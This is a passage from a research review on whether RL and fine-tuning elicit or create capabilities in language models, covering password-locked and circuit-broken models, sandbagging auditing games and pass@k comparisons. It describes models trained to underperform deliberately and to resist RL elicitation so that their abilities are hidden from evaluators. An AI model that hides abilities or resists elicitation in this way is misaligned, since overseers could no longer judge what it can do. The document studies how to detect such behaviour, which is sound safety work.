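All of these results take the base model's success rate as given, but nobody knows that rate on the tasks that matter most. If a model fails a thousand times, its true rate could still be as high as 0.3% at the 95% confidence level, and the RL optimum at $\beta=0.1$ would then succeed about 98% of the time. The true rate could also be one in a million, which would put the optimum at 2%, or the model could have no practical chance of succeeding. An evaluator cannot work out the rate from the model's probabilities either. *The Coverage Principle*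 points out that coverage cannot in general be estimated, because it depends on the unknown distribution of good responses.

Theory is weaker still on transfer between tasks. The formula for the optimum treats each question separately, and the theorems about linear models assume fixed features, whereas a real network changes its features as it learns. Researchers therefore need experiments to find out whether practice on a thousand easy exercises raises the success rate on a hard one from one in a million to one in a hundred. They can test for transfer by withholding a whole family of tasks from training, as they have done with privilege escalation (gaining administrator rights on a computer).

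*Controlling Sharpening in LLM Post-Training* (2026) treats scores over many attempts as the clearest practical proxy for diverse reasoning, but notes that a high score does not prove a model has found strategies outside its base distribution. If a trained model solves a task that its base model failed 10,000 times, the base model might still have solved it on attempt 30,000. To find out, researchers would have to keep sampling, or start from a model whose hidden abilities they already know.

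## Experiments on models with a deliberately hidden ability

Researchers can test an elicitation method by deliberately hiding an ability in a model. They train the model to perform badly unless its prompt contains a password, then try to recover the ability without the password. The model still performs well with the password, so they know how much there is to recover.

Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues introduced this design in *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models* (2024). They fine-tuned a capable model to give strong answers when the prompt contained the password and to imitate a much weaker model when it did not. Most prompts without the password contained a decoy phrase, which taught the model to respond only to the real password.

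Tan, Le and Williams-King (2026), in *A Causal Model for Locating and Unlocking Sandbagging in Model Organisms*, score a method by the share of the hidden ability that it recovers:

$$R=\frac{a_{\text{elicited}}-a_{\text{locked}}}{a_{\text{unlocked}}-a_{\text{locked}}}$$

Here $a_{\text{locked}}$ is the model's accuracy without the password, $a_{\text{unlocked}}$ its accuracy with the password, and $a_{\text{elicited}}$ its accuracy without the password after elicitation. If a model scores 20% without the password, 80% with it and 65% after elicitation, the recovery rate is 75%. The rate can exceed 100% because training may improve a model in ways that the password does not.

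### How many demonstrations it takes

Greenblatt and colleagues locked models of about 7 billion parameters. Their four main tasks were writing programs, solving competition mathematics, explaining bugs in code, and answering MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge. On the tasks with long answers, SFT on a single good demonstration was often enough to recover most of the hidden performance, while MMLU required a few hundred demonstrations. They think this is probably because a full worked answer carries more information than a single letter and is harder to memorise.

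Poor demonstrations limited how much performance training could recover, even when there were many of them. Locked models trained on demonstrations from Llama 7B, a weaker model, outperformed Llama but often fell far short of their own performance with the password. Evaluators of new frontier models face the same problem. Greenblatt and colleagues cite Anthropic's evaluation of Claude 3, which used demonstrations from an earlier version of Claude.

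In the code-explanation task, the results of SFT depended on who wrote the demonstrations. SFT on good reference explanations left performance well below the level reached with the password. The hidden skill had come from a model trained partly by a form of RL, which had outperformed SFT on those references. When Greenblatt and colleagues used that model's own explanations as demonstrations, SFT recovered nearly all of the hidden skill.

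Recovery also spread beyond the tasks in the training data. On competition mathematics, demonstrations from one subject or difficulty level worked as well as demonstrations from all of them. In models locked on both programming and mathematics, training on one helped unlock the other. This usually held even when each area had its own password, although results on MMLU varied by subject.

Later work confirms the main result on more models. In *Reference-Grafting Matches Fine-Tuning at Eliciting Sandbagged Capabilities*, Le, Tan and Williams-King (2026) locked eleven models of 1.5 to 32 billion parameters on school science questions. Supervised fine-tuning recovered 90% to 103% of the gap on each model.

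### When only a score is available

Greenblatt and colleagues also tried to unlock the models without good demonstrations, using only a check of whether each answer was correct. In expert iteration, they drew 640 attempts per round, fine-tuned the model on the best 64 and repeated this 50 times, for 32,000 attempts in all. They class this as RL, but it is self-training on fresh attempts. In iterated DPO (direct preference optimisation), the model made two attempts at each problem, and training made the better one more likely relative to the worse one. They also tried PPO but struggled to get it to work, and they did not use GRPO. Their results therefore apply to simpler methods related to the RL that developers now use.

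Both methods recovered most of the hidden ability in programming and code explanation. They did much worse on mathematics. There, the locked model imitated Pythia-1B, a small model that is very bad at mathematics, so it rarely produced a correct solution to learn from. RL failed on a model locked to produce random tokens, as expected, because RL needs some successful rollouts.

SFT was much less sensitive than RL to which weak model the locked model imitated. When Greenblatt and colleagues varied the weak model, SFT needed about the same number of demonstrations each time, or slightly more when the locked model produced random tokens. This fits the theory, in which a demonstration counts equally however unlikely the model was to produce it. A failed RL run is weak evidence about whether an ability is present, since RL may recover the same hidden ability from one starting point and not from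 another.

Doing SFT before RL can help. Greenblatt and colleagues fine-tuned locked models on a few answers from Pythia-7B, a mediocre model but better than the one the locked models were imitating, and then applied RL. This often reached high accuracy in fewer steps than RL alone. They found it best to stop SFT earlier than its test scores suggested. The demonstrations do not have to show the full ability, as long as they make success common enough for RL to learn from. For instance, if they raise the success rate from 0.01% to 5%, the share of 16-rollout groups with at least one success rises from 0.16% to 56%.

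*Removing Sandbagging in LLMs by Training with Weak Supervision* (Ryd et al., 2026) takes the same approach, which Tan and colleagues describe as fine-tuning on weak demonstrations, then RL. It suits cases where evaluators can produce mediocre solutions and recognise better ones.

In *Exploration Hacking*, Jang, Falck and colleagues (2026) found that models trained to underperform can resist RL elicitation, and that supervised fine-tuning (SFT) on example solutions quickly recovered the hidden ability. If RL fails to elicit an ability, evaluators should therefore try SFT before concluding that the model lacks it.

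### Where prompting stops working

Greenblatt and colleagues made no special effort to protect their models against clever prompts, so their locks are a poor test of prompting. In *The Elicitation Game*, Hofstätter and colleagues built a harder lock by adding a second stage of training, called circuit breaking, which changes the model's internal representations as well as its answers when the password is absent. They compared prompting with SFT and with anti-refusal training, which teaches a model to comply with requests it would normally refuse. Prompting recovered the hidden ability on multiple-choice questions, even from circuit-broken models. On a programming task, only fine-tuning unlocked the circuit-broken model.

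Niyigaba, Prasad and colleagues (2026), in *Eliciting sandbagged LLM capability via structural interventions on attention-head functional networks*, later tested several methods on the locked Mistral models that Hofstätter and colleagues released. One method put five correctly answered questions in the prompt, and another supplied the opening words of the model's answer. For SFT, they either updated all the weights or trained a small set of added ones (LoRA). The table gives accuracy in percent for a model that learned only from raw text ("raw") and one trained to follow instructions ("instruct").

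| Method | Password lock, raw | Password lock, instruct | Circuit-broken, raw | Circuit-broken, instruct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opening words supplied | 57.0 | 50.3 | 60.8 | 25.4 |
| Five examples in the prompt | 57.8 | 51.4 | 26.8 | 28.1 |
| SFT, added weights only | 39.2 | 21.5 | 55.2 | 34.0 |
| SFT, all weights | 28.2 | 17.8 | 58.4 | 29.4 |

On the plain password locks, both kinds of prompt did better than SFT. Circuit breaking roughly halved the score from prompting with five examples, to about the level of guessing on four-option questions, but supplying the opening words still worked on one of the two models. The poor SFT results on the plain locks are consistent with the earlier studies. Niyigaba and colleagues took their demonstrations from MMLU, while the released models hide knowledge about weapons and hacking, and Greenblatt and colleagues found that multiple-choice tasks need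 many more demonstrations than other tasks.

Prompting also had inconsistent effects on models that had no lock and had only been instructed to underperform. Five examples in the prompt raised Qwen3-32B from 27% to 73% on MMLU but lowered Mistral-24B from 24% to 16%. SFT on four demonstrations raised both models, to averages of 64% and 68% respectively, but Qwen's results had a standard deviation of 19 points between runs. With sixteen demonstrations, Qwen's average rose to 74% and the standard deviation fell to 2. A single SFT run on a handful of examples can therefore miss an ability that a few more examples would reliably recover.

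SFT does not always recover the hidden ability from circuit-broken models either. Le and colleagues built their own circuit-broken models, and none of their methods, including SFT, recovered more than 19% of the gap. The models still had the ability, since their accuracy with the password stayed within four percentage points of the original ceiling. Hofstätter and colleagues had more success with fine-tuning, so the outcome seems to depend on how researchers apply circuit-breaking and how they train against it.

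Multiple-choice scores can also overstate recovery. Le and colleagues edited the internal activations of one of the released circuit-broken models. This appeared to recover 89% of the gap when they measured only which answer letter the model favoured. When the model wrote freely, much of its text was incoherent, and the recovery rate for coherent answers was only 35%.

### The auditing games

In these experiments, the researchers knew which models they had locked. AISI and its collaborators tested the methods under more realistic conditions in *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025). A red team hid abilities while preparing five models, and a blue team had to work out which models were underperforming and on which tasks.

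Two of the five were locked versions of Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct that imitated a model with 8 billion parameters. Cedar underperformed on a wide range of tasks, while Oak underperformed only on InterCode CTF, a set of hacking exercises. Oak's password was the number of spaces used to indent the list of available tools.

The blue team, which was not allowed to train the models, spent 160 person-hours studying them, mainly by reading transcripts and trying different prompts. It classified one of the five models correctly, and Cedar was the only one it was willing to see deployed. Prompting improved Cedar's scores less than those of some harmless models.

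In the next phase, the blue team had 80 person-hours and could train the models. For each task it tested, it fine-tuned the model repeatedly on one successful transcript from a version of Claude Opus and kept the training checkpoint with the best score. This inflates the scores a little, because the team chose the checkpoint using the same evaluation. The effect on Cedar was still clear, since one demonstration of a task always raised its score on that task above its score with the password. The blue team ran out of time to train on the hacking exercises, but the researchers did so after the game, and one demonstration raised Oak's score by 35 percentage points.

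The blue team still classified only two of the five models correctly, because SFT also improved some harmless models, one of which gained 10 points on a set of difficult science questions. A gain from training is therefore poor evidence of deliberate underperformance, but an evaluator who only wants a model's best score can use the higher score whatever the cause.

Training a model on one task did not reliably bring out its hidden ability on another. Cedar gained 17 points on the hacking exercises after training on a science question, and Greenblatt and colleagues had seen similar transfer between tasks. Oak gained nothing on the hacking exercises after training on demonstrations of other tasks. An evaluator therefore cannot assume that training on a harmless task will reveal a model's ability on a dangerous one.

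Anti-refusal training also failed. It reduced refusals to almost zero, but scores on most tasks fell. The method had worked on locked models in earlier studies, including *The Elicitation Game*. Taylor and colleagues note that those studies often used training data much closer to the evaluation tasks.

Taylor and colleagues did not test RL. They suggest it for tasks where nobody can write a good demonstration but the result can be checked reliably, and for reasoning models whose own style of thinking might suffer from imitating another model.

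### From locked models to real ones

An ability that a model has been trained to hide may be easier to recover than one it fails to show naturally. Researchers have usually just trained the model to do the hidden task well, so that ability may be easier to bring out than one the model picked up incidentally. Greenblatt and colleagues also trained their weak models to imitate the strong answers, which left RL more correct attempts to reinforce than a real case might offer. On two of their four main tasks, fine-tuning on the weak model's own answers slightly improved accuracy, so even bad training data could bring back some of the hidden ability.

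Greenblatt and colleagues tested whether the method of locking mattered by training models of 18 million parameters on a toy task with 32 simple functions. Unlocking a model took two to four times as much data if it had been locked from the start of training than if it had learned the full task first and was locked afterwards. Even the harder cases needed few demonstrations, but this may not hold for larger models or more complex tasks.

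The locks also look simple internally. Tan and colleagues adjusted a model's internal state along one direction at one layer to match its value when the model answers honestly. This restored the ability in 28 of 33 runs on models locked by instructions, SFT or RL, with a median recovery rate of 96%. The direction depends on how the researchers produced the lock. A direction that Le and colleagues took from models instructed to underperform recovered almost none of the ability in password-locked models. A natural failure may have yet another mechanism, so a method's success against a password lock is only weak evidence that it would work on a natural failure.

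A lock could also be harder to undo than an ordinary failure that nobody trained into the model. For example, a clearer prompt may be enough to correct a model that calls its tools in the wrong format. A locked model has been trained to fail and, in the case of circuit breaking, to keep failing under elicitation. Models that underperform for their own reasons are a third case. Taylor and colleagues think these models might adapt to resist elicitation, or might be easier to catch because they would have to reason about when to fail.

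Even if RL or SFT fully recovers a locked model's ability, this is evidence only that the method can elicit an existing ability, not that it can create a new one. Greenblatt and colleagues count a model as having an ability if some reasonable prompt brings it out without supplying the ability itself. For example, the prompt may ask the model to translate like a professional, but it may not include a French–English dictionary. Password-locked models meet this definition by construction, because the password brings out an ability they already have.

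Outside such experiments, elicitation and teaching are hard to tell apart. *Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors* (2026) points out that either can raise a model's score from the same starting point. It proposes measuring how much predictive information a model absorbs from its training data, instead of looking only at performance.

In the auditing games, too, it was hard to tell whether a demonstration had unlocked a hidden ability or taught a new one. A single demonstration of tic-tac-toe brought most of the models close to a perfect score, but their opponent always played the same way, so a model could win by copying the moves. On the hacking exercises, the password raised Oak's score by only 13 points, while one demonstration raised it by 35, a recovery rate of about 270%. Some of the extra 22 points may be ability that the password failed to unlock. In a practice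 game, another locked model scored 29% on the same exercises and 46% with its password, still below the original model's 56%. But Oak may also have learned something about using tools from Claude's transcript, and comparing its score with the password score does not show how much each contributed.

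## Experiments in mathematics and code: trained models against their base models over many attempts

Researchers can use an ordinary base model's own score over many attempts as the reference for judging what RL added. They have no password score to measure how much there is to recover, because nobody has deliberately hidden an ability in the model. If the base model matches the RL-trained model once both get enough attempts, RL mainly made existing solutions more reliable, but it may have added something new if the trained model keeps solving tasks that the base model fails. Most of these experiments use mathematics and programming, where researchers can easily check thousands of attempts with an answer key or a set of tests.

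### How the curves can cross

Researchers plot pass@k against k for both models. Suppose a base model succeeds on 5% of its attempts at every task, while the trained model succeeds on 90% of its attempts at half the tasks and never solves the rest.

| Attempts (k) | Base model | Trained model |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 45% |
| 10 | 40% | 50% |
| 14 | 51% | 50% |
| 100 | 99% | 50% |

The trained model scores nine times as high as the base model on a single attempt, but the base model overtakes it at 14 attempts and ends up solving almost twice as many tasks. The trained model is therefore better for a user who wants one answer, but an attacker with a verifier and a hundred tries would do better with the base model.

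The curves look different when RL improves success on tasks that the base model almost never solves. If training raises the success rate on a task from one in 100,000 to 1%, the gap between the models is one percentage point at k = 1, 63 points at k = 100 and 99 points at k = 1,000. By k = 1,000,000, both models solve the task nearly every time, so the gap has closed. A gap that widens with k is therefore evidence that training enabled the model to solve tasks the base model could not solve within that many attempts.

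### Base models catch up

Much of the debate about RL is a response to experiments by Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025). In *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, they compared models before and after RL in mathematics, programming and reasoning about images. For mathematics they used four Qwen2.5 models, with 7 to 32 billion parameters, and Llama-3.1-8B. None of these had gone through SFT before RL. Most of the trained versions came from a public project, SimpleRLZoo, which had used GRPO and rewarded only correct answers. The six mathematics benchmarks ranged from grade-school problems to AIME. For programming they tested two models, with 7 and 14 billion parameters, that had both had some fine-tuning before RL. They drew 128 attempts per problem on most of the larger benchmarks and 1,024 on the small competition sets. They used the same prompt before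 and after RL, with no worked examples.

The trained models led in every comparison at k = 1, where k is the number of attempts, but the base models caught up after tens or hundreds of attempts. On Minerva, a benchmark whose answers often have complicated forms, the 32-billion-parameter base model was about 9 points ahead at k = 128. Oat-Zero and DAPO, two RL models known for high AIME scores, led their base models by up to nearly 30 points at k = 1 but scored below them at the largest k.

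Because those models came from different projects, Yue and colleagues also trained Qwen2.5-7B themselves with six RL algorithms, each on the same 2,000 competition problems. The table shows the percentage solved of 821 unseen problems of the same kind and of MATH500, a standard set of 500 competition problems.

| Training | Unseen problems, k = 1 | Unseen problems, k = 256 | MATH500, k = 1 | MATH500, k = 256 |
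|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (base model) | 10.2 | 69.1 | 34.5 | 96.2 |
| GRPO | 25.1 | 68.3 | 74.4 | 97.2 |
| PPO | 26.8 | 69.2 | 75.2 | 97.2 |
| Reinforce++ | 28.0 | 69.7 | 75.4 | 96.8 |
| RLOO | 28.1 | 69.2 | 75.0 | 97.4 |
| ReMax | 23.8 | 67.5 | 73.5 | 96.6 |
| DAPO | 26.5 | 67.0 | 75.6 | 96.4 |

All six algorithms more than doubled the score on single attempts but barely changed the score over 256 attempts. The choice of algorithm made little difference to either score. Yue and colleagues conclude that base models overtake trained ones when both get many attempts, but these figures look more like a tie. Over 256 attempts, three of the six algorithms ended slightly above the base model on the unseen problems, and all six did on MATH500.

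When Yue and colleagues continued the GRPO run from 150 to 450 steps, the single-attempt score on unseen problems rose from 25.1% to 28.3%, but the score at k = 256 fell from 68.3% to 63.9%. The base model scored 69.1% at k = 256, so the trained model solved about 43 fewer problems. Adding a small drift penalty left single-attempt accuracy about the same and lowered the score at k = 128. Raising the number of rollouts per question from 8 to 32 helped slightly. Trained models also give less varied answers, so Yue and colleagues raised the temperature until the trained model's output was as random as the base model's, but it still scored lower than the base model.

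The researchers then compared which problems each model solved. One 7-billion-parameter base model solved 23 of the 30 AIME problems from 2024. Its RL-trained version solved 19, all of which the base model had also solved. On about fifty consecutive programming problems, the starting model solved 23 and the trained model solved 20, only one of which the starting model had not solved.

Yue and colleagues also measured perplexity, which reflects how improbable a text is under a model, averaged over its tokens. The RL model's answers were no more improbable under the base model than the base model's own more typical answers. They take this as a sign that the base model already contained these lines of reasoning. But the check covered only two AIME problems, and an average over a thousand tokens can hide a few very unlikely ones on which the answer depends.

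A distilled model, by contrast, scored clearly higher than its base model at every k. DeepSeek had made it by fine-tuning Qwen2.5-Math-7B on solutions written by its much stronger model R1. Yue and colleagues explain that R1's solutions introduce patterns of reasoning that the Qwen model lacked, whereas RL can reinforce only what the model itself produces. This matches the theory, but R1 had itself been trained with large-scale RL, so the distilled model's gain may be partly due to RL.

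Later tests mostly agree. Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *What RL Brings to Reasoning*, drew 512 attempts from each model at 120 AIME problems. Qwen3-4B trained with GRPO scored 19.8% at k = 1, compared with 10.3% for the base model, and 51.9% compared with 43.3% at k = 64. At k = 256 the two were nearly level, at 61.4% and 61.6%. An 8-billion-parameter model trained with RL finished 1.5 points behind its base model. *What Broke & Why* reports a version of the experiment that cost about three dollars, in which RL raised pass@1 by 2.1 points and lowered pass@64 from 66.7% to 63.3%. In chess, *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* (2026) found that RL improved pass@1 without consistently improving pass@16, because in harder positions training could also make wrong moves more likely. All these models are small by current standards, but in a conference talk Yue and colleagues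 reported the same pattern in a preliminary test on Magistral-medium, a reasoning model that was close to the frontier in mid-2025.

### What pass@k can miss

A model that makes enough attempts will sometimes reach the right answer by bad reasoning. AIME answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so 1,024 random guesses would include the correct one about 64% of the time. If a base model guesses more widely than a trained one, its success rate will rise faster with more attempts, even if it is no better at solving the problems.

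Yue and colleagues tried to rule out guessing by reading the solutions. In the grade-school set, they checked the problems that each model solved in fewer than 5% of its attempts. Each model had 25 such problems. The base model produced at least one fully correct solution to 24 of its problems, and the RL model to 23. For AIME, they first removed problems that the model could sometimes answer without any working, which left 18 of the 30. Among the hardest of these, the base model reasoned correctly at least once on five of the six problems they could judge, and the RL model on four of six. Guessing therefore doesn't explain the result, although the AIME check covers only a few problems.

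Programs are better evidence than mathematics answers, because a program that passes every test is rarely a lucky guess. With many attempts, the starting models caught up on programming problems too. But the 14-billion-parameter programming model had started from a model distilled from R1, which was itself trained with RL. If the starting model matches its RL-trained version over many attempts, the second round of RL added little, but the first round, in R1, may still have added a great deal.

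A trained model's own pass@k curve can also understate what it learned in training. Zhang and colleagues built a hybrid that generates text with the base model but uses the RL model's token wherever the two models' most likely next tokens differ, which is at about 4% of positions. The hybrid recovered 90.5% of RL's gain on single attempts. At k = 256, it solved 67.5% of the AIME problems, about six points more than the RL model and nearly six points more than the base model, though the difference from the base model could be due to chance. The hybrid needs both models at every step, so it is more a diagnostic tool than a practical method. The results suggest that RL taught the model some useful choices and separately made its answers less varied, and that pass@k mixes the two effects.

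The loss of variety may not be inherent to RL either. Standard methods reward each attempt separately, so a model gains nothing by trying a second approach when its first usually works. *Controlling Sharpening in LLM Post-Training* describes a small change that makes any such method reward success within k attempts instead.

### Short answers and narrow problem sets

Setlur and Kumar, of Carnegie Mellon University, accept that RL mostly sharpens the base model, concentrating probability on answers the model already favours. They argue that this holds only when answers are limited to about 8,000 tokens, the set of problems is narrow, and the reward is 0 or 1 for the final answer. Under these conditions, the easiest way to earn more reward is to repeat whatever has already worked. Each success makes the same solution more likely, and the model explores less and less. Yue and colleagues' comparison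 of six algorithms fits this description closely, with 2,000 competition problems, yes-or-no rewards and a limit of 8,192 tokens.

In earlier work by the same researchers, RL that rewarded only the final answer rarely solved problems that the starting model had failed over a large number of samples. When the reward also covered intermediate progress, the trained model solved many problems that the starting model had not solved with best-of-256 sampling. This is direct evidence that RL can solve problems that the starting model would not solve in a realistic number of samples. It also fits the theoretical result that feedback on each step removes the hardest part of the search.

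Setlur and Kumar think that a final-answer reward can lead to discovery too, if training encourages the model to chain skills it already has. Many models are better at checking a solution than at writing one. Such a model can attempt a solution, find the mistake and try again, and the more rounds it completes, the more likely it is to reach the right answer. RL rewards these longer chains, so the model learns to produce sequences that the base model would rarely have sustained. A limit on answer length reduces the number of rounds the model can complete.

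Liu, Diao and colleagues argue in *ProRL* (2025) that prolonged RL expands the range of problems a model can reason through. That range narrowed in the run that Yue and colleagues extended to 450 steps, so extra steps alone are not enough to expand it.

### Learning to combine known skills

Mathematics benchmarks have a basic weakness for this comparison because nobody knows what a base model learned about them from its original training text. Yuan, Chen and colleagues (2025) avoided this problem in *From f(x) and g(x) to f(g(x))* by inventing a task. They wrote 25 functions that transform a string of characters and gave them meaningless names such as func_16. One function puts brackets around each character, and another deletes adjacent repeats. The model must predict the output without running code. A level 1 problem applies one function, a level 2 problem applies one function to the output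 of another, and so on.

Training had two stages. In the first, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct worked through single-function problems with the definitions in the prompts. The researchers then fine-tuned it on its correct solutions with the definitions removed, so that it had to memorise what each function name meant. In the second stage, the model practised on problems that gave only the names of functions from one group. The tests used combinations of the other functions.

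RL on single functions alone brought accuracy to about 90% at level 1, but left it below 25% at level 2 and close to zero at levels 3 to 6. When RL included level 2 problems, accuracy rose from 5% to about 30% at level 3 and from 1% to about 15% at level 4, although the model had never practised on problems that combined more than two functions.

As a control, Yuan and colleagues also applied several rounds of self-training to the same level 2 problems.

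| Second-stage training on level 2 problems | Accuracy at level 2 | Accuracy at level 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Self-training | 15% | at most 2.6% |
| RL (GRPO) | 64% | 27% |

The difference is far larger than the 8 to 11 points that Chaudhry measured on counting problems. At levels 1 and 2, the gap between the RL model and the model before RL shrank as the number of attempts, k, grew, just as in the mathematics experiments. But at level 5, it widened from about 4 points at k = 1 to about 25 points at k = 1,024.

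The skill carried over to Countdown, a puzzle in which the player combines given numbers to reach a target. A model that had learned the basics of both tasks solved 17% of three-number puzzles. After RL on nested string functions, but not on Countdown, it solved 35%. A model that had the same RL but had never learned the basics of Countdown failed completely.

A more modest reading of these results is that RL corrected a habit, which is closer to elicitation than to creation. Before RL, more than half of the model's answers at level 3 ignored the nesting. The first stage had trained the model only on single functions, so it may have picked up the habit of applying one function and stopping. RL on nested problems removed that behaviour entirely, and most of the remaining mistakes were slips in applying a single function. Yuan and colleagues also cite other researchers who improved this kind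 of combination with examples in the prompt. But self-training should have corrected a mere habit too, and it barely helped.

Other studies narrow down when RL teaches models to combine skills. In *OMEGA* (2025), RL on separate mathematical skills often raised accuracy on each above 69%, but the models still failed on most problems that needed two skills. Yuan and colleagues would expect this, because nothing in that training rewarded combining skills. *Compositional Reasoning in Language Models under Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (2026) likewise found that training on separate skills may not be enough for combined tasks, though training on combined tasks improves the separate skills.

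*Select and Improve* (2026) is harder to reconcile with the results of Yuan and colleagues, as the paper itself notes. It applied RL to chains of three to five arithmetic problems. If the earlier SFT had included some two-part chains, RL extended the skill to longer ones. Without them, RL brought no improvement, even though the model could do each part. One likely reason for the difference is how often each model could already succeed. Yuan and colleagues used RL on two-function problems, which their model could already solve some of the time. A model that has never chained anything will probably almost never complete a chain of three to five parts, so GRPO has almost nothing to reinforce.

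### Getting the same gains by sampling

If RL only sharpens the base model, it should be possible to sharpen the model without training it. Karan and Du (2025), in *Reasoning with Sampling*, tried this by drawing answers from the power distribution, in which the probability of an answer $x$ is proportional to $p(x)^\alpha$, where $p(x)$ is its probability under the base model. They found that $\alpha=4$ worked best. An answer twice as likely as another under the base model then becomes 16 times as likely.

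Lowering the temperature has a similar aim but works one token at a time, so the results can differ. Suppose a model has three possible two-token answers, "ab" with probability 0.4 and "ba" and "bb" with 0.3 each. At a temperature of 1/4, the first token is "b" about 83% of the time, because its original probability is 0.6. The power distribution weights whole answers, so the first token is "a" about 61% of the time, because "ab" is the most likely answer. Karan and Du argue that this helps with reasoning, where a plausible first step can lead only to weak continuations.

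Nobody can compute the power distribution directly, since that would mean adding up the probabilities of every possible answer. Karan and Du approximate it with the Metropolis–Hastings algorithm, a standard method in statistics. The model writes a block of 192 tokens. The algorithm then picks a random position in the text so far, has the model rewrite everything from that point on, and accepts the new version $x'$ in place of the old version $x$ with probability

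$$\min\left\{1,\;\frac{p(x')^{\alpha}\,q(x\mid x')}{p(x)^{\alpha}\,q(x'\mid x)}\right\},$$

where $q(x'\mid x)$ is the chance of proposing $x'$ from $x$. It repeats this ten times before the model writes the next block. The method uses no verifier, no training data and no second model.

They compared it with models trained with GRPO on mathematics problems. The table gives accuracy in percent for a single final answer on MATH500 and HumanEval, the 164 programming problems that OpenAI wrote for Codex.

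| Model and test | Ordinary sampling | Low temperature | Power sampling | GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B, MATH500 | 49.6 | 69.0 | 74.8 | 78.5 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, MATH500 | 49.8 | 62.8 | 70.6 | 74.0 |
| Phi-3.5-mini, MATH500 | 40.0 | 47.8 | 50.8 | 40.6 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B, HumanEval | 32.9 | 51.2 | 57.3 | 53.7 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, HumanEval | 32.9 | 52.4 | 62.2 | 56.1 |
| Phi-3.5-mini, HumanEval | 21.3 | 58.5 | 73.2 | 13.4 |

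For the two Qwen models, power sampling came within four points of RL in mathematics and beat it in programming, which the RL runs had not trained on. Its largest win over RL, on Phi-3.5-mini, is little evidence about sampling, because that RL run ended with a lower score than its own base model. Lower temperature alone accounts for much of the improvement. For Qwen2.5-Math-7B, it gave two thirds of GRPO's gain over ordinary sampling, so an experiment that samples its base model at the wrong temperature will greatly overstate the effect of RL.

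Power sampling takes a lot of compute. On MATH500 it generated 8.84 times as many tokens as ordinary sampling, which Karan and Du equate to about one pass of GRPO over a training set of the same size, and the extra compute is needed again for every new question. At a fixed block size, the multiplier also grows with the length of the answer, so an answer ten times as long would take about 88 times as many tokens as ordinary sampling would use for that length. Guo, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Sample Where You Struggle*, reduced the compute by rewriting mainly around the points where the model is uncertain. *Power-SMC* (2026) develops many candidate answers in parallel and did at least as well as the original sampler in 13 of 16 comparisons.

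The gains have not carried over to harder problems. Zhang and colleagues ran Karan and Du's sampler on Qwen3-4B with a limit of 8,192 tokens. On the 2024 AIME problems it scored 9.6%, about the same as ordinary sampling, while taking the most likely token at each step scored 16.7% and the RL model scored 23.1%. Long answers seem to be partly responsible, since the share of AIME responses that never reached a final answer rose from 12% to 22%. Even on MATH500, the sampler recovered only 18% to 27% of RL's gain across three models. Sharpening helps when the model's most likely answers tend to be right, which is less often true of hard problems. RL depends less on this because it rewards correctness.

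A method that takes much less compute did better on AIME. The RL model began nearly every answer with the word "Alright", and when Zhang and colleagues forced the base model to do the same, its accuracy rose from 10.0% to 13.2%, about a third of RL's gain. Forcing it to write "Wait" at set points, as the RL model also tended to do, lowered accuracy to 4.5%. Prompting can therefore reproduce some of what RL adds, but the researchers needed the trained model's answers to find out which word to use.

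### Tool use and the timing of RL

An agent that uses tools can learn things midway through a task, so RL might have more to improve. In *Does RL Expand the Capability Boundary of LLM Agents?*, Zhai, Shao and colleagues (2026) repeated the comparison on a model that answers questions with a search tool. They varied both the number of attempts and the number of searches allowed in each. Some questions needed two searches in sequence. For example, an agent may have to find out who directed a film before it can look up that person's nationality. An agent allowed only one search per attempt can't reliably answer such a question, however many attempts it gets.

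In one experiment, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct was trained on 200 questions, once with GRPO and once with SFT on expert solutions. Each version then had 64 attempts at every question in a test set with 100 questions of each kind.

| Kind of question | Before training | SFT | RL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics, no tool | 84 | 89 | 84 |
| Two independent searches | 82 | 85 | 86 |
| Two searches in sequence | 77 | 73 | 81 |

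On the sequential questions, the pattern was the reverse of the one in mathematics. The RL model scored slightly lower than the base model on single attempts, at 33.5% against 36.3%, but higher after about four attempts. Zhai and colleagues conclude that RL expanded what the agent can do.

The margin is small, though, since RL gained five questions and lost one. A split at least that uneven would arise by chance about 22% of the time. The starting model could also fail a question 64 times and still have a success rate of more than 4% per attempt on it. Zhai and colleagues themselves describe the mechanism as reweighting strategies that the model already had. Their result also conflicts with that of Oh and colleagues, who found that base models often overtook post-trained ones at tool use.

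The difference between RL and SFT is better supported. The RL model solved nine sequential questions that the SFT model missed, while the SFT model solved one that the RL model missed. The SFT model also repeated itself more, producing about 15 different search sequences per question over 64 attempts, compared with 40 for the starting model and 46 for the RL model. Both methods trained on the same questions, but the SFT solutions came from expert annotations. There was no comparison with a model fine-tuned on its own solutions, so the difference could come from the expert demonstrations as much as from the training method.

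The effect of RL may also depend on when it begins. In *RL Excursions during Pre-Training*, Bansal, Mohri and colleagues (2026) trained a 1-billion-parameter model from scratch on 50 billion tokens and applied GRPO to copies saved during training. On the copy saved after only 4 billion tokens, RL raised accuracy on grade-school problems from about 2% to 18%, and also raised pass@32. These figures exclude some runs on the earliest copies that did not improve at all. When SFT came first, pass@32 rose during SFT and then fell slightly during RL. Bansal and colleagues conclude that RL narrows a model's range only after SFT has already trained it on solutions to the same questions.

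SFT cannot be the whole explanation, because the mathematics models that Yue and colleagues tested had not gone through it either. In the same experiments, SFT alone beat RL at k = 8 and k = 32 when it used about 23 solutions per problem instead of one. On harder competition problems, RL applied directly to the saved copies was less effective than SFT until the researchers added 10 billion tokens of mostly mathematical text to the original training. Quadrupling the size of the model did not increase the gain from RL.

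### Why the results conflict

The studies disagree partly because they stopped at different numbers of attempts. In Zhang and colleagues' experiment, the RL model was still 8.6 points ahead at k = 64, but the lead was gone by k = 256. If they had stopped at 64, they would have reported an expansion. Bansal and colleagues stopped at 32 attempts, and Zhai and colleagues at 64. Their curves might have met those of the base models later, so their results do not contradict those of Yue and colleagues, who went up to 1,024.

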